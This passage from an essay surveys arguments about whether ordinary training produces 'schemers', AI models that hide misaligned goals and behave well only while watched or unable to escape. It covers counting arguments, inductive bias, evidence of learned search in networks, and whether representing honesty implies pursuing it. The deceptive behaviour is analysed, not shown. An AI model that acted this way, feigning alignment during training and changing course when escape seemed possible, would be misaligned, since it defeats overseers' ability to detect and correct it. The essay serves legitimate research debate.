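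He gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument. Training seems to have many ways to produce a schemer, and nobody has a strong account of why it would avoid them all, so he thinks the possibility should be taken seriously. He admits that this reasoning is unprincipled. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model somewhat better than humans that has coherent goals, understands its own situation and was trained by the standard methods of the time on long, varied real-world tasks. Under those conditions, a capable planner exists and training has already reached it, so the counting argument bears only on which goal training favours.

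### Counting functions or counting programs

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody in which a network learns to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each. Almost every function that fits the examples gets nearly all the other questions wrong, and one picked at random would get about 0.005% of them right. By the logic of the strict argument, we should expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on the rest, but in the experiment they cite, it generalised.

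Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards errors on held-out data, and found networks that fit the training data but do badly on new examples. In one experiment with two classes, ordinary training with SGD reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, even though many nearby settings of the weights fit the training data almost perfectly and scored below 53% on new ones.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

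Evan Hubinger answered that the parody counts the wrong things, and that a sound argument would count the programs, or settings of the weights, that compute each function. Simple functions have many more of these. Suppose every program is 100 bits long. If a rule for addition takes 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs follow the rule. If storing the training examples takes 60 bits, only 40 are left to determine the answers to new questions, so 2⁴⁰ programs memorise. About a trillion times as many programs follow the rule as memorise. Counting this way leads to the prediction that networks generalise, and Hubinger held that the same style of reasoning could still support a worry about deception. A commenter on the essay gave the intuition that a program that takes its goal from whatever bits are already there is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness".

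Another commenter asked what the counting still adds once we weight everything by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. To predict a bad outcome, we would have to show that the simple goals compatible with training are bad.

Both versions need a measure, a rule for how much each set of networks counts. Carlsmith notes that his "count" is a loose stand-in for one. The measure that matters is the probability, over random starting weights and the order of the examples, that a training run ends in a given set. An approximation theorem establishes only that the set isn't empty, so the probability could still be anything, including zero. Hubinger said he would be happy to count over the actual weights of neural networks, but that nobody understands that space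 well enough to do it effectively.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle.

| How we choose the chord | Probability |
|---|---|
| Two random points on the circle, joined up | 1/3 |
| A random point on a radius, with the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
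| A random point in the disc, as the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

Every method is uniform over something, and "random" has no meaning until we choose one. A commenter objected that the choice hardly matters for AI, because friendly goals would get a tiny share under almost any measure not rigged in their favour. The post's author replied that only a vanishing fraction of the DNA sequences that could build an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs again and again. Rarity alone therefore does not show that training is unlikely to produce friendly goals. But legs help an animal survive, and people disagree about whether friendly goals get a comparable advantage in training.

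The parody refutes the argument from counting functions, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 0.1%. The addition network shows that training can favour competence on new questions. A schemer would also be competent on new questions, so this evidence doesn't show whether training favours a schemer or a model with the intended goal. Belrose and Pope give other arguments that address this difference. One is that networks tend to learn functions that change slowly with the input, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. This argument is relevant because it concerns what training favours. Its strength is uncertain, because networks do learn sharp distinctions when a task requires them, and learning a general ability to plan might also produce this change in behaviour.

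### Red barns and inductive bias

The dispute resumed after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In the book's online supplement, they explain why an AI might end up with goals that nobody trained it to have: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." An AI that has learned to paint a barn red might have acquired a preference for smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, and its behaviour in other situations would depend on which preference it had acquired.

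One critic objected that this ignores inductive bias. In the coin game, a vast number of strange rules fitted the altered training episodes, but the agent learned to fetch the coin. A defender replied that under any reasonable guess about which networks training is likely to produce, the unwanted generalisations still vastly outweigh the wanted ones. The critic then asked why that argument doesn't also rule out image classifiers, or assistants that follow instructions in languages that weren't in their instruction training.

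They disagree about how regular training is. The book suggests that an AI's preferences might be chaotic enough for two training runs to give different results. But Felix Draxler and colleagues found in 2018 that the networks from separate runs are connected by continuous paths along which the loss stays low, and Luca Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that networks trained on different data often end up with interchangeable internal representations. These results make chaos less likely, at least for the kinds of network studied. They don't show that training produces the goal people want. Even a perfectly predictable procedure gives the wrong goal if nobody knows which data would specify the right one, as the critic agreed.

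Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to evolution, which is better evidence than a list of possible motives because it actually happened. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet few men try to donate to sperm banks. But this is a single case, and evolution works differently from gradient descent. Hubinger and colleagues note that evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets every weight directly.

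A list of possible motives also does not show which ones deserve attention. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* says that the vast majority of possible goals fall outside the familiar candidates, such as the intended goal or a close proxy for it, but that for most of these other specific goals, it is hard to explain plausibly how an AI would come to have them.

### Fitting curves

Davis (2024), in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, thinks the idea that networks have hidden goals misdescribes the technology. The title uses a deliberately dull name for deep neural networks. A straight line fitted to points by minimising the squared error doesn't contain a procedure for minimising squared error, and a network is a more flexible curve. Davis quotes the engineer Jack Gallagher, who compares the debate to discussing crash tests with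 people who insist that a car's wheels must be made of little cars.

Davis still sees dangers, but expects them to come from agents that people build on purpose. Suppose someone trains a network to predict how each action will change a bank balance, then adds a program that searches for the action predicted to raise the balance most. If that action is theft, the system will steal. The network has generalised as expected, but its designer chose the wrong thing to predict.

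This usefully corrects the habit of reading intentions into the word "training". As Davis says, it cannot rule out a network that searches, because functions are very general. One reader replied that the phrase "function approximator" doesn't specify how the network computes the function. Looking ahead is so useful in chess that it would be surprising if a strong network didn't do it at all. Whether a network searches matters only if it changes the output for some input. We never test every input, and a stored list of good moves will behave very differently from a working search in a position that is new to both.

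Another reader asked for a definition of "simple" that explains what networks learn. A tiny circuit can compute the parity of a few bits out of many, but networks struggle to learn it from noisy data. Scientists spent decades looking for regularities in how proteins fold, but networks learned to predict the shapes from messy data. Measures such as leap complexity explain why parity is hard to learn, but nobody knows how to calculate them for proteins, let alone for an AI's goals. Calling a network a fitted curve therefore doesn't tell us how the curve continues where there are no data.

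### Looking for search in trained networks

Opening up trained networks gets round much of this. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weights with which a transformer can run gradient descent on examples in its prompt. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the output at 3. Take the model wx, start at w = 0, and use half the total squared error as the loss, with a learning rate of 0.1. One step gives

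w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1

so the prediction is 3. An attention layer without the softmax can get the same number directly. It multiplies the query, 3, by each key, 1 and 2, and uses the results to weight the values, 2 and 4:

0.1 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 3

A second layer can take a second step, to w = 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5, which is closer to the correct answer of 6.

So far, this is only an existence result. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small transformers on many such problems, and the trained networks' predictions closely matched those of gradient descent. In later work, they found a similar process in transformers trained to predict the next item in artificial sequences. Training can therefore produce this algorithm, or something like it, in small networks on well-structured problems.

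Lingfeng Shen and colleagues objected that developers don't train ordinary language models specifically on regression prompts, and that these models' weights don't look like the hand-built ones. In tests on the language model LLaMA-7B, learning from the prompt changed the model's outputs in different ways than gradient descent did, and the two reacted differently to the order of the examples. The algorithm is in doubt even for linear regression. Deqing Fu and colleagues found that transformers approach the answer much faster than gradient descent would, at a rate more like that of Newton's method. It is still unknown whether language models do anything like this with natural text. If they do, they are searching for a rule that fits the prompt, which is very different from searching for a plan to change the world.

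The evidence from chess is more direct. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, without the full program's tree search. In some positions, interfering with what the network had computed about the square of a future move disrupted its choice of the current move unusually strongly. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a simple probe of the network's activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. In 2025, Diogo Cruz reported that the same network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and seems to consider alternative lines. That year, Thomas Bush and colleagues also found internal plans in an agent trained on the puzzle game Sokoban, and showed that altering these plans changed the agent's actions.

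These networks have a practical size and came out of ordinary training, so for board games and puzzles nobody needs to argue from what a network could implement. Hubinger and colleagues guessed in 2019 that a network without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like one to play chess well, and the look-ahead found in Leela partly supports this. But that look-ahead falls short of their definition of an optimizer, which requires an explicit objective for comparing the options. The experiments also don't test whether a learned objective would differ from the intended one, because in both games the network was trained on exactly what its developers wanted.

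### Networks that represent honesty

Reassuring arguments about alignment need the same four claims. People sometimes find it comforting that language models have a good grasp of human values, and it is hard to deny that they do. Carlsmith estimates how many weights a concept such as honesty could take up. If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them for concepts of this complexity, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most a million weights on average. So a network of feasible size can represent honesty, and training has produced networks that do.

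But a schemer would also need the concept of honesty to seem honest. A network can represent a value without pursuing it, so the reassuring conclusion depends on training favouring networks that pursue the value.

Carlsmith's arithmetic weakens the argument that training will favour a schemer because its goal can be simpler. Once a model has the concept of honesty, it needs only a pointer to that concept to make honesty its goal. Fifty bits are enough to pick out any one of 2⁵⁰ concepts, so at one weight per bit, the simplest possible goal would save at most about 50 weights out of a trillion. This is a toy calculation, and Carlsmith doubts that goals really work like pointers, but it suggests that simplicity makes little difference to whether training produces a schemer.

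The choice would then depend on other features of training, above all the data. If honest answers and answers that people like always coincide in the examples, like doors and redness, a perfect score doesn't show which the model has learned to give. Examples in which people would prefer a false answer, but training rewards the true one, can separate the two. These examples would not expose a schemer that recognised them as part of its training, because it would give the true answer there too.
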